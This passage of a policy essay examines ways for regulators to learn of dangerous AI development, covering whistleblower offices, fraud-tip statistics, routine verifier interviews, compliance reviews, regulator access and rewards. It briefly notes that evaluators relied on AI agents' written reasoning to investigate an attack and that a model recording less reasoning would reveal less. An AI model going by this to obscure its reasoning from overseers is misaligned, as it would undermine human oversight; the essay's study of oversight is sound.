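Ten people in Beri and Baker's sample had grudges, and their reports still succeeded, so a grudge alone isn't a reason to dismiss an employee's report. But the sample includes only successful reports, so it can't show how often reports from people with grudges are wrong.

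Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and the law behind it:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law.
3. Forbid employers to retaliate.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
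7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

Most of these are sensible, but the 30 cases can't show that they work. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who reported without success and people who stayed silent. Without those groups for comparison, nobody can tell why some people report successfully and others don't. For instance, at least 12 of the 30 reported despite doubting that anyone would act, but the same doubt may have silenced many others.

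Fame distorts the results too, because a list of notable whistleblowers is less likely to include people who stayed anonymous and probably more likely to include people who received death threats. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, finding that four in 30 sought anonymity would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

### How much do tips uncover?

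Ganz and Koch illustrate the effectiveness of whistleblowing by stating that in other industries it brings 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite Katyal's law review article for these figures, which almost certainly come from the 2016 *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body whose members supply the cases. In that edition, 39.1% of cases came to light through tips and 16.5% through internal audit. The 2018 edition gives 40% and 15%, so it can't be the source of the 16.5% figure.

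The pattern still holds in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), where tips exposed 43% of fraud cases and internal audit exposed 15%. Only 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly 24% of the cases, still more than internal audit did. Some of the anonymous tips may also have come from employees.

These percentages cover only frauds that somebody discovered and a fraud examiner chose to submit. They don't show what share of all frauds come to light through tips, because nobody can count the frauds that remain hidden. They also don't measure the effect of legal protection, since many people would have reported without it.

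Hotlines seem to help, though it is unclear how much. In the ACFE data for 2016, organisations with a hotline discovered 47.3% of their cases through tips, compared with 28.2% at organisations without one. But larger organisations are more likely to have hotlines, and they may get more tips simply because they employ more people.

The figures may not apply to AI. Fraud is illegal and usually leaves a trail of payments, so an accountant can often confirm a tip from the books. A warning about a model's design may concern a future danger that experts disagree about. Customers and suppliers, who provide about a third of fraud tips, can notice a false invoice but not a change to an unreleased model. Insiders could therefore matter more in AI than in fraud, but an official would find it harder to confirm what they reported.

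Tips can also arrive late. In the ACFE data for 2026, frauds revealed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with six months for those caught by surveillance or monitoring. A developer could train and release a model in less than a year, so an office that waited for a complaint might often act too late.

### Making conversations with outsiders routine

A whistleblower stands out partly because most of her colleagues never speak to an official. Baker and colleagues propose to change that. Their paper is about how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, but a national regulator could use the same idea.

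The developer would regularly send relevant employees to a building near its offices that an outside verifier had secured. All visits would be the same length, so the company couldn't identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed. Meeting in person also avoids a weakness of encrypted messages, which are little use if an employer has compromised the whistleblower's computer or is filming her screen.

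An employee may know that something is false without realising that it matters. During a visit, she could read what her company had told the verifier about her work and point out any mistakes. She would use a supervised computer, with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen. The company and the verifier would agree in advance on what she could disclose, allowing a high-level description of a violation but not a copy of the model's code.

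The visits need not take much time. If 287 people, the number OpenAI listed for GPT-4, each visited the verifier for an hour every three months, the company would lose about 1,150 working hours a year, less than one full-time employee works. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so a verifier would have to concentrate on the most relevant staff. The company might leave someone out or send an impostor, but anyone involved in the deception could reveal it.

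The scheme would work less well if only a few loyal people knew the secret. If the verifier asked about a design known to three people, the company would soon identify the source, even if the visits were routine. Asking the same question about every large model would hide the source better. AI could also weaken the scheme by doing more of the work, leaving fewer human witnesses. The proposal comes from a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and Baker and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are.

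#### Interviews in compliance reviews

Another way to reach staff is a third-party compliance review, in which an outside organisation checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

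A reviewer who reads only organisation charts and board minutes learns how the company intends to manage risk. Interviews can reveal what people actually do, including unwritten habits. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. A routine interview would also give the example researcher a reason to be talking to an outsider.

Homewood and colleagues warn that many of the pressures that deter whistleblowers also lead employees to censor themselves in reviews. They recommend private interviews, with anonymity that staff can trust and a clear explanation of what the NDA allows. Employees would have good reason to say less if the company chose the interviewees or put a lawyer in the room.

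The company usually chooses and pays the reviewer, who may want to be hired again. No type of firm is an obvious choice either. When Homewood and colleagues compared the options, organisations such as METR knew a lot about frontier models but had no experience of compliance reviews, while the large accounting firms had that experience but lacked expertise in frontier models. A joint review could combine their skills but would cost more.

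Giving reviewers access also creates risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They rate a model's architecture and development process as highly confidential, and a company could leave both out of a modest review. Even a reviewer with full access would check only whether the company had kept the promises in its framework. If the framework didn't mention readable reasoning, the company could pass the review with the design that worries the example researcher.

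### Who has access now?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access may include the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

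With these powers and the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool, the Commission could carry out most of the investigation described above. Investigating a model still in training would be harder because the Act's rules depend on a company placing its model on the EU market. A developer might dispute a request about a system it had used only internally.

The California Attorney General can also demand records and receive reports from whistleblowers. But an official who can legally demand evidence may still have to argue over whether the company has supplied it, as in Bonta's dispute with OpenAI over his subpoenas.

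Government AI institutes have more technical knowledge but less power. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation, though its brief test of Astra gave outsiders some evidence that didn't come from OpenAI. In the United States, giving the federal government early access to models is voluntary, so a developer could withhold the model that an insider had warned about.

Private evaluators also need an invitation to investigate. METR and the others who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, so the same access would reveal less about a model that wrote down less of its reasoning.

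In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match the pledge. It is unclear how far either has done so. An embedded evaluator could notice a new design long before its release, without waiting for a whistleblower. But a company that keeps its projects separate could embed someone and still show them very little. The arrangement would be most useful if evaluators could speak privately to any employee, ask about projects nobody had mentioned to them, and publish their findings without the company's approval.

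### Should whistleblowers receive rewards?

The best argument for rewards is that people who report wrongdoing can lose their careers. A payment could make up for part of that loss and persuade people who would otherwise stay silent to report. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They also point to the SEC's programme, which recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though some of those cases might have succeeded without a reward.

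One objection is that money attracts bad reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 whistleblowers. The other tips were not necessarily false, since cases take years and only some lead to a penalty large enough for an award. But somebody had to read every tip, and if the SEC's whistleblower team of 30 to 50 people had done this alone, each person would have handled between 500 and 830.

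Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. A company has less reason to obey the law if it expects to be punished either way, but an office that rejects false reports avoids this problem. This is a good answer to the worry about deterrence, but it doesn't address the time spent on false reports instead of true ones, or the harm to a company that has to reveal its secrets to disprove a false one.

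By Bayes' rule, rewards make a report less credible only if they increase false reports by a larger proportion than true ones. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed allegations, which should discourage people from inventing them. It would do less to discourage honest but mistaken reports, because the people making them expect to be proved right.

Money might also weaken the moral motives that most of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have, though Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting. A reward could tempt someone to wait until a violation became more serious and the likely penalty grew. The SEC's rules partly discourage waiting because, as Debevoise notes, they require information to be timely as well as original and credible.

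The SEC's model has a more basic problem in AI. It pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, and there is no penalty if a danger breaks no law. The example researcher would get nothing for an accurate warning about a legal design, while a colleague who reported a late incident form might be paid. The sums would also not be large under current Californian law. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a share of 10% to 30% would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, well below the median annual pay that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers.

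A fixed payment for a confirmed danger would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which dangers counted, and an official might be reluctant to pay for a disaster that never happened. For now, the case for protecting people's jobs and shares is stronger, since this helps them whether or not the company broke a law. Rewards make more sense once an office has enough experts to tell a good report from a bad one. An office that offered rewards earlier might receive more warnings than it could check.
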